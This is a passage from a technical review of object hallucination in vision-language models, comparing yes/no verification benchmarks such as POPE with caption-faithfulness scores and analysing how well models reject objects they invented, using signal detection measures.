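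The description scores also measure different things. CHAIR does not count omissions, while THRONE's score includes recall. In Wang and colleagues' table, coverage has a rank correlation of only about 0.25 with yes/no F1. Qwen-VL, the second-best model on the yes/no questions, had the lowest coverage. Applying the THRONE formula to the AMBER models, with 1 − CHAIR as precision and coverage as recall, lowers the correlation with yes/no F1 from 0.83 to about 0.55.

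*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) found a similar effect of coverage in text. Language models used timing data to explain decisions in Formula 1 races, so a program could list every fact that a good explanation should include. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision of six models (0.89) but stated only 46 per cent of the relevant facts, so it ranked last once the score included recall.

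However, recall cannot explain the whole difference. Ranking the 11 THRONE models by precision alone gives almost the same order as ranking them by the combined score (correlation 0.90). Given that figure and the reported 0.2, the correlation between POPE and precision can be at most about 0.65.

The effect of caption length is harder to assess. Median description length in THRONE ranged from 103 characters for LRV-Instruction-v2 to 555 for mPLUG-Owl. LRV-Instruction-v2 had the fourth-highest precision, probably in part because its descriptions were short. Wang and colleagues did not limit how much each model wrote and published no average lengths, so readers cannot use the table to correct the correlation for length.

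Both samples are also very small. The approximate 95 per cent interval runs from −0.45 to 0.71 for the THRONE result and from 0.38 to 0.96 for the AMBER result, so a true correlation of around 0.5 is compatible with both. The real uncertainty is larger, because the intervals are calculated as if the models were independent, but several share a language model or training data.

### Successive versions of a model

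Kaul and colleagues emphasize three pairs in which one model is the successor of the other. The newer model generally did better on POPE but slightly worse on THRONE. In two of the pairs, the drop on THRONE was tiny. LLaMA-Adapter fell from 68.7 in version 2 to 68.1 in version 2.1, and MiniGPT-v2 scored 75.2, compared with 75.5 for MiniGPT-4. When the researchers accepted a majority of the nine verdicts instead of requiring all nine to agree, MiniGPT-v2 scored higher than MiniGPT-4, 71.7 to 71.3.

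The case for a negative relation therefore depends mostly on LLaVA. From v1.3, which the researchers trained themselves with the official code, to v1.5, the POPE F1 rose from 73.0 to 86.1 while the THRONE score fell from 76.5 to 66.8. The published precision and recall on POPE give the hit and false-alarm rates:

| | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* | POPE F1 | THRONE, COCO | THRONE, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
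| LLaVA-v1.3 | 98.4% | 71.3% | 1.6 | −1.35 | 73.0 | 76.5 | 45.9 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 90.8% | 20.1% | 2.2 | −0.25 | 86.1 | 66.8 | 48.4 |

Both sensitivity (*d′*) and the criterion improved. With v1.3's *d′* and v1.5's criterion, F1 would have been about 79. So roughly half of the gain on POPE came from requiring more evidence before answering yes, which does not necessarily make descriptions more faithful.

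The effect of the criterion on v1.3 is even clearer on POPE-C. There, v1.3's precision was 7.7 per cent, so it confirmed about 12 absent objects for every present one. Yet about 80 per cent of the objects in its descriptions were real. Its *d′* of 1.6 suggests that it is a moderately good checker with a very low threshold for answering yes. Judged by F1, it looks like a poor checker that describes well, which the one-way view rules out.

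A better criterion would explain why POPE improved without a matching gain in descriptions, but not why the descriptions got worse. The descriptions may not have gotten worse, because none of the three pairs of models declined when Kaul and colleagues repeated THRONE on 5,110 images from Objects365, a dataset that has more kinds of object and that none of the models had been trained on. On these images, v1.5 scored higher than v1.3, MiniGPT-v2 scored higher than MiniGPT-4 (46.8 against 44.9), and the two LLaMA-Adapter models tied at 42.8.

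THRONE reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between models' scores on the two datasets, and takes this as evidence that its benchmark measures a general property of each model. But that figure excludes one model as an outlier. With all 11 models, the paper's tables give a correlation of about 0.70, and only removing LLaVA-v1.5 brings it above 0.9. The outlier was therefore almost certainly LLaVA-v1.5, which is also the clearest example of better yes/no answers with worse descriptions. Its next successor, a LLaVA model built on the language model Mistral, had the highest THRONE score on both datasets.

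### Wrong labels and weak lures in POPE

A test that ranks models unreliably cannot correlate strongly with any other measure. The 17 newer models that Neuhaus and Hein tested have average F1 scores on POPE that range only from 85.7 to 90.1 per cent. Correcting POPE's labels moves InternVL2.5-26B from first place to tenth, InternVL2.5-78B from twelfth to second, and PaliGemma2-3B from fourteenth to fourth. The rank correlation between the F1 scores before and after the correction is 0.0.

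Rankings by *d′* are more stable, with a correlation of about 0.6 between the original and corrected labels. That is still low for two versions of a test with the same images and mostly the same questions. If POPE's F1 ranking does not predict the ranking on a corrected POPE, a weak correlation with captions is little evidence for or against a link between checking and describing.

*SpecLook* (2026) gives an example of how much the labels matter. It describes a system that decides whether a model can answer a question after a single look at the image. On POPE, 234 of the answers the system accepted after one look were wrong according to the original labels. With the corrected labels, 137 of these were right, 41 belonged to ambiguous questions, and only 56 were real errors. The original labels also understated how well the system's reliability score separates right answers from wrong ones.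 Its AUC rose from about 80 to 89 per cent or more with the corrected labels.

Weak lures are a separate problem, since POPE chooses them without using the image itself. *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?* (Xie, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to find the absent objects that best match each image. On Objects365, the precision of six models from 2024 and 2025 fell from 81–87 per cent with lures chosen by co-occurrence, as in POPE's adversarial version, to 71–81 per cent with lures chosen by CLIP.

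They also wrote lures that attach a false description to an object in the image, such as a car of the wrong colour. On COCO images, these lowered precision by 9 to 24 points compared with POPE's adversarial lures. The false descriptions also separated the models much better. Published *d′* values range from 1.3 to 2.1 with the false descriptions and from 2.4 to 2.6 on adversarial POPE, which is about a quarter of the spread.

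The models' ranking changed too. The two sets of F1 scores have a rank correlation of only 0.43, although both come from yes/no questions about COCO images. False descriptions test attributes and relations as well as the presence of objects, so the two tests measure partly different abilities. Still, the choice of lures alone can make the rankings from two yes/no tests differ about as much as those from POPE-C and THRONE.

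### Newer models

Few developers publish scores for newer models on both yes/no tests and free descriptions. *InternVL3.5* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, includes three benchmarks in its hallucination table, among them POPE, but none that tests free descriptions. Its predecessor, *InternVL3* (2025), included MMHal-Bench, which uses open questions, and reported small declines on it despite overall progress on hallucination. Papers on reducing hallucination often report both CHAIR and POPE, but for old models. For example, *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) uses LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2, all from 2023.

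*FINER*, a study of how models respond to questions with one false detail, has results for three models from 2025. The POPE and RePOPE columns are averages over the three kinds of lure, and RePOPE is POPE with corrected labels. CHAIR and coverage are measured on AMBER's images.

| Model | POPE accuracy | RePOPE accuracy | CHAIR | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4% | 92.4% | 5.3% | 64.0% |
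| InternVL3.5-8B | 88.7% | 91.5% | 6.9% | 61.3% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 89.6% | 91.9% | 7.9% | 68.6% |

With the original labels, models that do better on POPE invent more objects, and the rank correlation between POPE score and faithfulness is −1. With the corrected labels, Qwen2.5-VL-7B moves from last place to first, which matches its low CHAIR score, and the correlation becomes 0.5. Three models in random order would give a correlation of −1 one time in six, and the RePOPE scores are less than a point apart, so neither correlation is strong evidence about current models in general. But a researcher could reach opposite conclusions from the same captions, depending on which labels the yes/no test used.

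The table also suggests that some of the progress since 2023 has been in coverage, which CHAIR does not measure. On AMBER, Qwen2.5-VL-7B invents about the same share of objects as the original Qwen-VL (a CHAIR score of 5.3 per cent against 5.5), but its coverage is 64.0 per cent instead of 49.4.

Answers to open questions provide some indirect evidence that general progress does not always make models more truthful. In *Trust but Verify*, Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues asked 12 models about 10,600 questions such as "What color are the planes on the concrete?" They scored each response on helpfulness (how much of the correct answer it contained) and truthfulness (how much of it was true). The correlation between the two scores was only 0.1. The old LLaVA-1.5-7B was the most truthful at 87.3 per cent, ahead of GPT-4o at 85.7 and the much larger InternVL2-26B at 82.2, although both newer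 models were more helpful.

These differences are small for an automatic measure whose correlation with human judgements of truthfulness was 0.57. The study also has no yes/no scores, so we can't tell from it whether models that were better at verification were less truthful. LLaVA-1.5 gave shorter and more cautious answers than GPT-4o. The gap in their truthfulness scores was wider on requests for a description (2.6 points) than on specific questions (1.0). We would expect this if GPT-4o's longer answers gave it more chances to be wrong.

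### A study that could settle the question

About 40 models would be enough to tell a weak correlation from a strong one. A measured correlation of 0.2 would then have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.48, and one of 0.8 would have an interval from about 0.65 to 0.89. The models should come from many different families, because ten variants of InternVL provide much less information than ten unrelated models. The sample should also include enough models of similar general ability to show whether the relation holds among them, since the AMBER result could come mainly from the gap between very weak and very strong models.

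The yes/no test and the captioning test should cover the same objects in the same images. *Beyond Global Editing* comes close with a variant called offline POPE, which checks whether absent objects appear in a model's captions instead of asking the model about them. For each image, researchers could choose some objects that are present and some that are absent but plausible in that scene, then recheck the labels by hand. They could then ask each model about every object and look for the same objects in its description.

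Researchers should score the yes/no test with *d′* instead of F1, or better still with the AUC from the model's probability of answering yes. They also need to compare the models' descriptions at equal coverage. They could cut each model's descriptions at the length where they mention, say, half of the objects present, and count the invented objects in what remains. Asking for more detail may not raise coverage. When Santillana told five language models to state every fact that the data supported, average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Models that never reach the chosen coverage would need a separate comparison at a lower level.

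The study should also measure how reliable each test is, for example by splitting the images into two halves and correlating the models' scores on one half with their scores on the other. Noise lowers the correlation between two tests approximately as follows:

$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_1\,r_2}$$

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests. If they were 0.6 and 0.9, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.59. Without this correction, a noisy yes/no test could make a single shared ability look like two loosely related ones.

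Even a reliable correlation of 0.5 would be of limited use to someone choosing between two models, because the one with the higher yes/no score would be more faithful only about two times in three.

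## Does a model reject the errors in its own descriptions?

To judge how well a model checks its own captions, researchers need four counts: true mentions it confirms, true mentions it denies, false mentions it confirms, and false mentions it denies. Most published tests report only some of these.

### What POPE's consistency check leaves out

When Li and colleagues checked captions against yes/no answers, InstructBLIP confirmed all 664 objects it had mentioned and MiniGPT-4 confirmed 961 of 1,034. InstructBLIP often says yes, but this rate is high even for InstructBLIP. On POPE, it confirmed about 94 per cent of the objects that were present, and at that rate it would have denied about 40 of the 664. It probably denied none because captions name the objects the model recognises best.

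The check provides little evidence about errors, though, because most of the mentions were true. InstructBLIP's CHAIR_I was about 2.5 per cent, which suggests that roughly 17 of the 664 mentions were false. If so, it confirmed all 17, but a model that confirms only 84 per cent of its false mentions would still confirm all 17 about one time in 20.

MiniGPT-4's result doesn't show how well it checks its own captions. Its CHAIR_I of 6.7 to 9.2 per cent implies that between 69 and 95 of its mentions were false, and it did not answer "Yes" for 73 mentions. It would be an excellent checker if those 73 were the false ones, but a useless one if they were all true. The counts also disagree, since only five of the objects that MiniGPT-4 answered "No" about appeared in its captions. The other 68 may have received answers with neither word, which Li and colleagues say happens occasionally.

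### How many of its inventions LLaVA-1.5 rejects

Sun and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 images, and a separate language model listed the objects in each description. They then asked LLaVA whether each object was in the image, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. It answered "No" for roughly 10 per cent of the objects it had mentioned.

They had no human labels for these objects, so they combined the confidence scores of three object detectors into a probability that each object was present. The objects that LLaVA denied tended to have lower probabilities, so most of them were probably inventions. But the measure is coarse, because their weights give a 15 per cent probability to an object that none of the detectors finds. They also do not report how many of the denied objects were inventions.

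Chen and colleagues identified the false objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 500 COCO images, asked the model only about those objects, and deleted the ones it denied. The share of mentioned objects that were false (CHAIR_I) fell from 14.3 to 9.3 per cent, and the share of captions with at least one false object (CHAIR_S) fell from 49.0 to 36.0 per cent.

The share of inventions that the model rejected follows from the two CHAIR_I scores. Of every 1,000 mentions, 143 were false and 857 true. All the true ones stayed in, so if *x* false ones remained,

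$$\frac{x}{857+x}=0.093\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=\frac{0.093\times 857}{0.907}\approx 88$$

The model therefore rejected 55 of 143 false mentions and reaffirmed the rest, about 61 per cent. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly confirmed about 20 per cent of absent objects, so it was about three times as likely to confirm an absent object when it had invented that object itself.

This test cannot give a *d′* because it included no true mentions. A model that answered no to everything would have brought both CHAIR scores down to zero. But the 10 per cent from Sun and colleagues allows a rough estimate. If LLaVA denies 100 of every 1,000 mentions and 55 of these are false, the other 45 are true. It then denies about 5 per cent of its true mentions and confirms the rest, so

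$$d'\approx z(0.948)-z(0.61)\approx 1.63+(-0.28)=1.35$$

For comparison, LLaVA-1.5's *d′* on POPE was about 2.2. The estimate is sensitive to rounding in the overall denial rate, since 8 per cent would give 1.6 and 12 per cent would give 1.2. The two studies also used different objects, as Sun and colleagues included anything the description named, while CHAIR covers 80 kinds of object.

A bigger problem is that CHAIR_I counts an object each time the caption repeats it, and captions presumably repeat real objects more than invented ones. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) counted each object once per caption. They found that 431 of the 1,663 objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions of 500 COCO images were false, or 26 per cent, although CHAIR_I for the same captions was only 14.0 per cent. If 26 per cent of the objects in the other study were also false, rejecting 39 per cent of the false ones would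 leave almost no denials for true objects. The *d′* would then be well above 1.35, so that figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

### A higher rejection rate for the same model

Wang and Lai also asked about both true and false mentions, so there is no need to combine two studies. When an object first appeared in a caption, they showed the model only the image and the question "Is there a *X* in this image?" They recorded the probability of yes relative to no and counted anything below one half as a denial.

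| Model and images | Inventions denied | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO | 62% | 0.90 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER | 58% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, COCO | 62% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, AMBER | 44% | 0.95 |

The AUC measures how well the probability of yes separates real objects from invented ones. If the evidence for real objects and the evidence for invented ones have the same spread, an AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a *d′* of about 1.8 and one of 0.95 to about 2.3. These two models and two other Qwen models each answered no for between 1 and 9 per cent of real objects.

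These answers therefore help a user judge whether an object is real, but they don't settle it. About 74 per cent of the distinct objects in LLaVA-1.5's COCO captions are real. At the rates above, that share rises to about 88 per cent among objects the model confirms and falls to between 4 and 29 per cent among those it denies.

The 62 per cent conflicts with the 39 per cent implied by Chen and colleagues' results for the same model and the same collection of photographs. Differences between the captions probably don't explain the gap, since their CHAIR_I scores were 14.0 and 14.3 per cent and their CHAIR_S scores 50 and 49 per cent. The difference in counting repeated mentions doesn't explain it either, because the gap also appears in CHAIR_S, which ignores repetition. Wang and Lai found an average of about 1.7 false objects in captions that had any. If LLaVA had independently rejected each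 one with a probability of 62 per cent, at least 44 per cent of the faulty captions would have lost all their false objects. In Chen and colleagues' test, only 27 per cent did.

The threshold for saying yes is a more likely explanation. The questions differed slightly, and one team read probabilities while the other prompted the model for a "Yes" or "No". Such small differences can matter. In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-3B check its own answers to visual questions and try again if it rejected one. Its final accuracy on one test ranged from 47.2 to 52.4 per cent, depending on which of eight verification prompts they used.

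A single level of sensitivity could produce both rejection rates. At a *d′* of 1.8, a model that confirms 38 per cent of its inventions would deny about 7 per cent of its true mentions. If its threshold for confirming dropped by 0.6 standard deviations, it would confirm 61 per cent of its inventions and deny about 2 per cent of its true mentions. Laubrock found that swapping the order of two answer options shifted the threshold by more than this on average. A rejection rate alone is a poor measure of self-verification for the same reason that accuracy on POPE is a poor measure of recognition.

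Wang and Lai also tested whether the caption itself influences the model's answers, by repeating the questions with the text written so far in the prompt. Models then confirmed 5.8 to 9.5 percentage points more of the objects they had invented, while the rate for real objects changed by at most 2 points. But they confirmed only 14 to 24 per cent of the invented objects they had denied without the text. If earlier sentences were the main reason why models write things they deny when asked, more of these answers should have changed. The test is indirect, because the question still named the object, which may be enough to direct the model back to the image.

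### Why a model's own inventions are hard lures

Testers choose the absent objects used as lures in POPE without regard to what a particular model gets wrong. The false objects in a model's own caption are a very different sample because of a selection effect. They are the absent objects for which the model has the strongest false evidence.

Signal detection theory gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose each absent object has two scores, one for how strongly the model is inclined to name it in a caption and one for how strongly the model is inclined to confirm it when asked. Both scores are normally distributed, and they are correlated to some degree. LLaVA-1.5 invented 431 objects across 500 images. About 77 kinds of object were absent from each image, so the invented objects are roughly the top 1.1 per cent on the first score.

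The other number needed is how often it confirms absent objects in general. POPE's 20 per cent is too high for this because many of its lures are unusually plausible. When Kaul and colleagues asked about all 80 kinds in every image, 58.7 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's yes answers were right. With about three kinds present per image and a hit rate near 90 per cent, this implies a false-alarm rate of about 2.5 per cent. The share of its own inventions that the model would confirm then depends on the correlation:

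| Correlation between the two scores | Own inventions confirmed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 7% |
| 0.4 | 16% |
| 0.6 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 58% |
| 1 | 100% |

LLaVA-1.5 confirmed between 38 and 61 per cent of the things it had invented in its captions, depending on the study. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65 to 0.8 between its captioning scores and its answering scores. So the evidence behind its captions and its answers overlaps a great deal, but the model can still reject around half of its inventions. Inventions have extreme captioning scores, so their answering scores tend to be less extreme, much as students with the highest marks on one test usually do a little less well on the next.

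The calculation is only a rough guide because it relies on the tail of the normal distribution and on an average precision over many kinds of object. The correlation could also be high without any misperception of the image, since a learned association between kitchens and sinks could raise both scores. Mistakes in the labels raise the correlation too. If the annotators overlooked an object, it counts as an invention when the model mentions it, and the model will rightly confirm that it is there.

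Selection also affects the true mentions. The objects that models correctly mention are easier to recognise than the average object present, so models confirm nearly all of them. Both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are higher than on POPE. This makes *c* more negative even if the model is no more inclined to say yes, as with POPE's adversarial lures.

This result is mixed evidence for the three views of how checking relates to describing. By one count, LLaVA-1.5 confirms most of the objects it invents, which fits the view that both tasks use a shared ability. But it also rejects many of them while accepting nearly all the objects it mentions correctly, which fits the view that checking is stronger. None of these studies tested the third view, that the abilities are separate, by comparing invented objects with other equally plausible absent objects.

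### Errors that a model shares with itself

A better test of the selection effect compares a model's verdicts on its own errors with its verdicts on other models' errors. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Verification Mirage*, using six open-weight models and five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions, then saw the image, the question and its own answer in a new conversation and judged whether the answer was correct. The answers were short, such as the name of a finding or the side of the body it was on, so the results do not carry over directly to captions.

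The models accepted 71.0 per cent of their wrong answers on average, and 48.5 per cent of all their verdicts were wrong. They also accepted more than 80 per cent of their right answers on each set of questions. The average rates imply a *d′* between about 0.1 and 0.7, depending on the question set. LLaVA-1.5 did much better than this on its own captions.

To separate shared errors from general leniency, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge every wrong answer the six had given, without saying which model wrote it. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. Their statistical model allowed for some models accepting more answers in general and for some models' errors being accepted more often by all the models. All six were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. Qwen3-VL-8B's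 ratio was 3.17, which means that if it accepted half of other models' comparable errors, it would accept about 76 per cent of its own.

The selection effect would produce this, but so would a model's preference for its own style of answer. Jin and colleagues therefore took 1,200 answers, half correct and half wrong, and measured models' preference for their own answers separately in each half. After adjustment, models accepted their own wrong answers about 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. For correct answers, the difference was about 10.5 points. The preference was 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.2 to 12.0.

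That extra preference depends heavily on Gemma-4-E4B, where it was 26 points. Without Gemma, the average falls to 3.3 points, and for Phi-4-Multimodal the preference was weaker for errors than for correct answers. Selection could also explain why a model prefers its own correct answers, because a model gives the answer it has the most evidence for, and that evidence will usually favour the same answer again, whether the answer is right or wrong.

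More direct evidence comes from an experiment that gave the models the image and the question again without the proposed answer. Where they had been wrong, they repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it 79.0 per cent of the time. In a separate scoring of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3 per cent of the new attempts were correct. These errors are therefore mostly stable misreadings that a second look rarely corrects. The correlation between the two scores must be close to 1.

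Medical images probably make errors unusually hard for models to reject. When Jin and colleagues compared five models on samples of medical and everyday images, the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on the medical ones. The form of the check may also matter, because a question like "Is there a clock?" gives the model something specific to look for, whereas a model asked to judge an answer can end up solving the same problem again.

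The proposed remedy, MirageCheck, makes the check more concrete. If the model accepts an answer, it solves the problem again without seeing that answer, then turns the difference between the two answers into a question about something visible, such as which side a shadow is on. This question is asked in a new conversation that contains only the image and the question, and MirageCheck keeps the original answer only if the resulting observation supports it.

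This reduced false acceptance from 68–76 per cent to 32–45 per cent across the five question sets. Most of the reduction came from stricter verdicts, which also lowered average acceptance of correct answers from about 84 to 62 per cent. Sensitivity improved only slightly. The *d′* implied by the average rates rose from about 0.4 to 0.6, which is still far below what LLaVA-1.5 achieves on everyday objects.

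### Signs of error that a yes/no answer misses

When a model wrongly confirms an object it invented, its internal activity may still differ from its activity for a real object. Wang and Lai looked for such differences in the hidden state, the array of numbers that a model computes at each token, as the model begins to write an object's name. They trained a linear classifier, which they call the scorer, to separate invented objects from real ones.

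The training needed no human labels. It started from four signals:

- how little the hidden state changes when a plain grey picture replaces the image
- how unlike the hidden states of objects in other captions it is
- how far the model's state has moved away from the image since the caption began
- how uncertain the model is about the next word

The scorer was first trained using the mentions that looked most suspicious on the four signals combined as examples of invented objects, and the least suspicious half as examples of real ones. After repeated training on its own revised labels, it had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.89. Asking the model was better, with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.95 for the same four models and two sets of images. Combining the two methods added 0.005 to 0.023 to the AUC.

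The improvement is small on average but concentrated in the cases where asking the model fails. Of the invented objects that a model had confirmed, the scorer placed 68 to 82 per cent in the riskiest 35 per cent of mentions, compared with only 17 to 29 per cent of the confirmed real objects. So the model's internal state contains some evidence against an invention even when the model clearly answers yes.

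Wang and Lai then used these scores while a model was writing. If an object's risk exceeded a threshold, their program backed up to just before the object's name, banned that name and let the model continue. They set the threshold so that the program would refuse a chosen share of mentions. A fixed probability would not have worked because the models differ so much in how readily they answer yes. Refusing 35 per cent of mentions required a threshold of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL. The results for LLaVA-1.5 on 500 COCO images were as follows.

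| Check used | Target share refused | Invented objects | Real objects | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 431 | 1,232 | 14.0% |
| Scorer | 20% | 223 | 1,151 | 9.3% |
| Question | 20% | 210 | 1,176 | 7.8% |
| Both | 20% | 183 | 1,198 | 6.9% |
| Both | 50% | 19 | 826 | 0.9% |

Using both checks at the lower setting removed more than half of the invented objects and less than 3 per cent of the real ones. Removing almost all the invented objects also removed a third of the real ones, because the two groups overlap at an AUC of about 0.9.

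The overlap is worst near the end of a caption. With one threshold for the whole text, the question check rejected 5 to 18 per cent of the real objects in the first fifth of the mentions, but 30 to 50 per cent in the last fifth. Invented objects are most common there, and the real ones are usually harder to recognise.

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, G and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of error even earlier, before the model had written anything. They trained probes (small classifiers) on the model's internal states from a single pass over the image and prompt, to predict whether its response would contain a hallucination. Across eight models and a range of tasks, the probes' AUC reached 0.93 for Gemma-3-12B, Phi-4-VL and Molmo 7B.

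For most models, the best predictions came from the last tokens of the prompt, where the model has already combined the image with the question. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, features of the image alone gave an AUC of about 0.79. Some hallucinations therefore have causes that precede the response, which is evidence that earlier sentences are not always the cause.

However, these values are not comparable with those for single mentions, because a probe can do well by recognising difficult images or questions, such as crowded scenes or requests to read small print. It would then predict that a response will probably contain an error, but not which object is false. This could help someone decide whether to trust a whole caption, but they would still have to check each object to correct it.

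### Type-2 sensitivity and meta-*d′*

Psychologists use a separate branch of signal detection theory for judgements about one's own answers. In a type-1 task, a person judges something in the world, such as whether a picture contains a clock. In a type-2 task, the person judges whether that answer was right, usually by rating their confidence. POPE measures type-1 sensitivity. A model checking its own caption is doing a type-2 task, because mentioning an object amounts to answering that it is present, and the model must now judge which of those answers are correct.

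The type-2 hit rate is the share of right answers with confidence above some threshold, and the type-2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers above it. Varying the threshold produces a type-2 ROC curve, and the area under it measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUC values for mentions are areas under such a curve, with the probability of yes as the confidence.

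This area alone does not show whether a person judges their answers well or simply has good evidence to begin with. Meta-*d′* is meant to distinguish the two. It is the type-1 sensitivity that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual sensitivity gives a measure of efficiency:

$$M=\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

A person with a *d′* of 2 and a meta-*d′* of 1 has an *M* of 0.5, so their confidence reflects only part of the evidence behind their answers. *M* can exceed 1 if their confidence draws on evidence they did not use for the answer.

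Researchers could calculate *M* for POPE, where a model chooses between yes and no. Cacioli (2026) argues in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that *M* is not suitable for open-ended answers. A model that answers "Paris" has not chosen between two alternatives, so there is no ordinary *d′* to divide meta-*d′* by. If researchers treat right and wrong answers as the two alternatives, both *d′* and meta-*d′* come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and *M* is close to 1 whatever the model does. The same objection applies to captions.

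Cacioli instead measured how much a model's confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether its answer is correct:

$$\text{meta-}I_{2r}=\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

*H* is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the confidence, and *I* is the amount that confidence removes. The ratio is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it reveals exactly which answers are right. As in Cacioli's temperature experiment, the measure of confidence was the average log-probability of the answer's words. Four language models without image input answered 5,000 trivia questions, with these results at the standard temperature:

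| Model | Accuracy | meta-*I*₂ᵣ | Type-2 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.15 | 0.76 |

Of the four models, the most accurate had the least informative confidence, and the rank correlation between accuracy and meta-*I*₂ᵣ was −0.8. With so few models, that could easily be chance, and on a second set of 3,000 questions the correlation was 0. An earlier version of the paper reported a perfect inverse relation, which disappeared when Cacioli corrected a scoring program that had marked many long but correct answers as wrong. In this sample, higher accuracy did not come with better self-assessment. When the models could decline to answer if their confidence was low, their ranking by gain in accuracy matched their ranking by meta-*I*₂ᵣ.

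The results for captions are similar. Of the four models Wang and Lai tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B invented the smallest share of objects on both COCO and AMBER, but at separating the invented objects from the real ones (measured by type-2 AUC), it ranked third on COCO and last on AMBER. Qwen3.5-9B invented the largest share on AMBER but ranked second there at separating them. The rank correlation between faithfulness and type-2 AUC is 0.2 on COCO and −0.4 on AMBER. Four models are too few to rule out a relation, but a developer cannot assume that the model with the most faithful captions is also the best at finding the errors in them.

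## When training changes one ability, does the other follow?

A correlation across models may only reflect their general quality. An intervention avoids this problem by changing one thing about a model and measuring both abilities before and after. But training often also changes how long the model's captions are and how readily it says yes, so a higher score does not always mean better recognition.

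### Training a model to list objects

Kaul and colleagues retrained two versions of LLaVA with an extra task. Before each of the original training tasks, they inserted a list of objects in the image with their rough positions, such as "bottom left", followed by six objects marked "absent". They chose absent objects that often appear alongside the present ones, so the type of scene alone would not reveal which objects were absent. They built the lists from boxes that annotators had drawn around objects in COCO and Visual Genome, another collection of labelled photographs. In the main test, the retrained model wrote such a list before describing the image or answering POPE's question.

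LLaVA-1.5's score for free descriptions on THRONE rose from 66.8 to 84.1. The model's precision and coverage both improved, so it did not become more faithful by saying less. Its F1 score on POPE rose only from 86.1 to 86.7. The values of *d′* and *c* in the table are new calculations from the published precision and recall on POPE.

| Model | THRONE score | POPE F1 | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
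| LLaVA-v1.3, original | 76.5 | 73.0 | 1.6 | −1.35 |
| Retrained, lists without absent objects | 79.1 | 78.0 | 1.7 | −0.83 |
| Retrained, lists with absent objects | 81.5 | 82.8 | 1.9 | 0.01 |
| LLaVA-v1.5, original | 66.8 | 86.1 | 2.2 | −0.25 |
| Retrained, no list written at test time | 78.6 | 84.8 | 2.0 | −0.08 |
| Retrained, list written at test time | 84.1 | 86.7 | 2.3 | 0.16 |

For LLaVA-1.5, the training alone produced about two thirds of the gain in descriptions, while *d′* on POPE fell slightly. Writing the list at test time produced the rest of the gain and raised *d′* to just above its original value. Each *d′* has a standard error of about 0.05, so neither retrained version clearly differs from the original in sensitivity.

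LLaVA-v1.3 shows the opposite pattern. Its POPE score rose by almost 10 points, and its descriptions improved by 5. More than half of the POPE gain would have occurred if the criterion had changed but *d′* had not.

A comparison within v1.3 isolates the effect of adding absent objects to the lists. When the lists came from COCO alone, this addition moved *c* from −0.85 to −0.36 and left *d′* at 1.6. POPE F1 rose from 77.1 to 80.0, but the THRONE score rose only from 79.4 to 79.9. Practice at writing "absent" made the model more likely to answer no, but had almost no effect on what it wrote unprompted.

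POPE may also understate the improvement in LLaVA-1.5's answers. On POPE-C, which asks about all 80 kinds of object, precision rose from 58.7 to 64.5 per cent while the hit rate stayed at about 86 per cent. That implies about a fifth fewer false alarms, which is a real but small gain in sensitivity.

The size of the gain in descriptions is harder to interpret. The extra training data covered the same 80 kinds of object that THRONE scores, so the model may partly have learned which objects COCO's annotators label. LLaVA-1.5 also started from an unusually low score on COCO, although it did better than v1.3 on Objects365. Kaul and colleagues report results for the retrained models only on COCO, where both problems would exaggerate the benefit.

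### Learning from a stronger model's captions

Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on up to 10,000 descriptions by a better model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which scores 88.9 on POPE. LLaVA's own POPE score fell below its original 85.9, and fell further as they added more training data. Its descriptions got worse too. On AMBER's images, the share of false mentions rose from 7.6 to 9.2 per cent, and the share of descriptions with any hallucination doubled from 31.2 to 62.7 per cent.

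They attribute this to the stronger model describing small details that LLaVA cannot make out. If LLaVA's encoder does not register a mouse beside a laptop, LLaVA can still learn that descriptions of laptops often mention one. On this account, the training teaches it to guess, which would harm both captions and answers.

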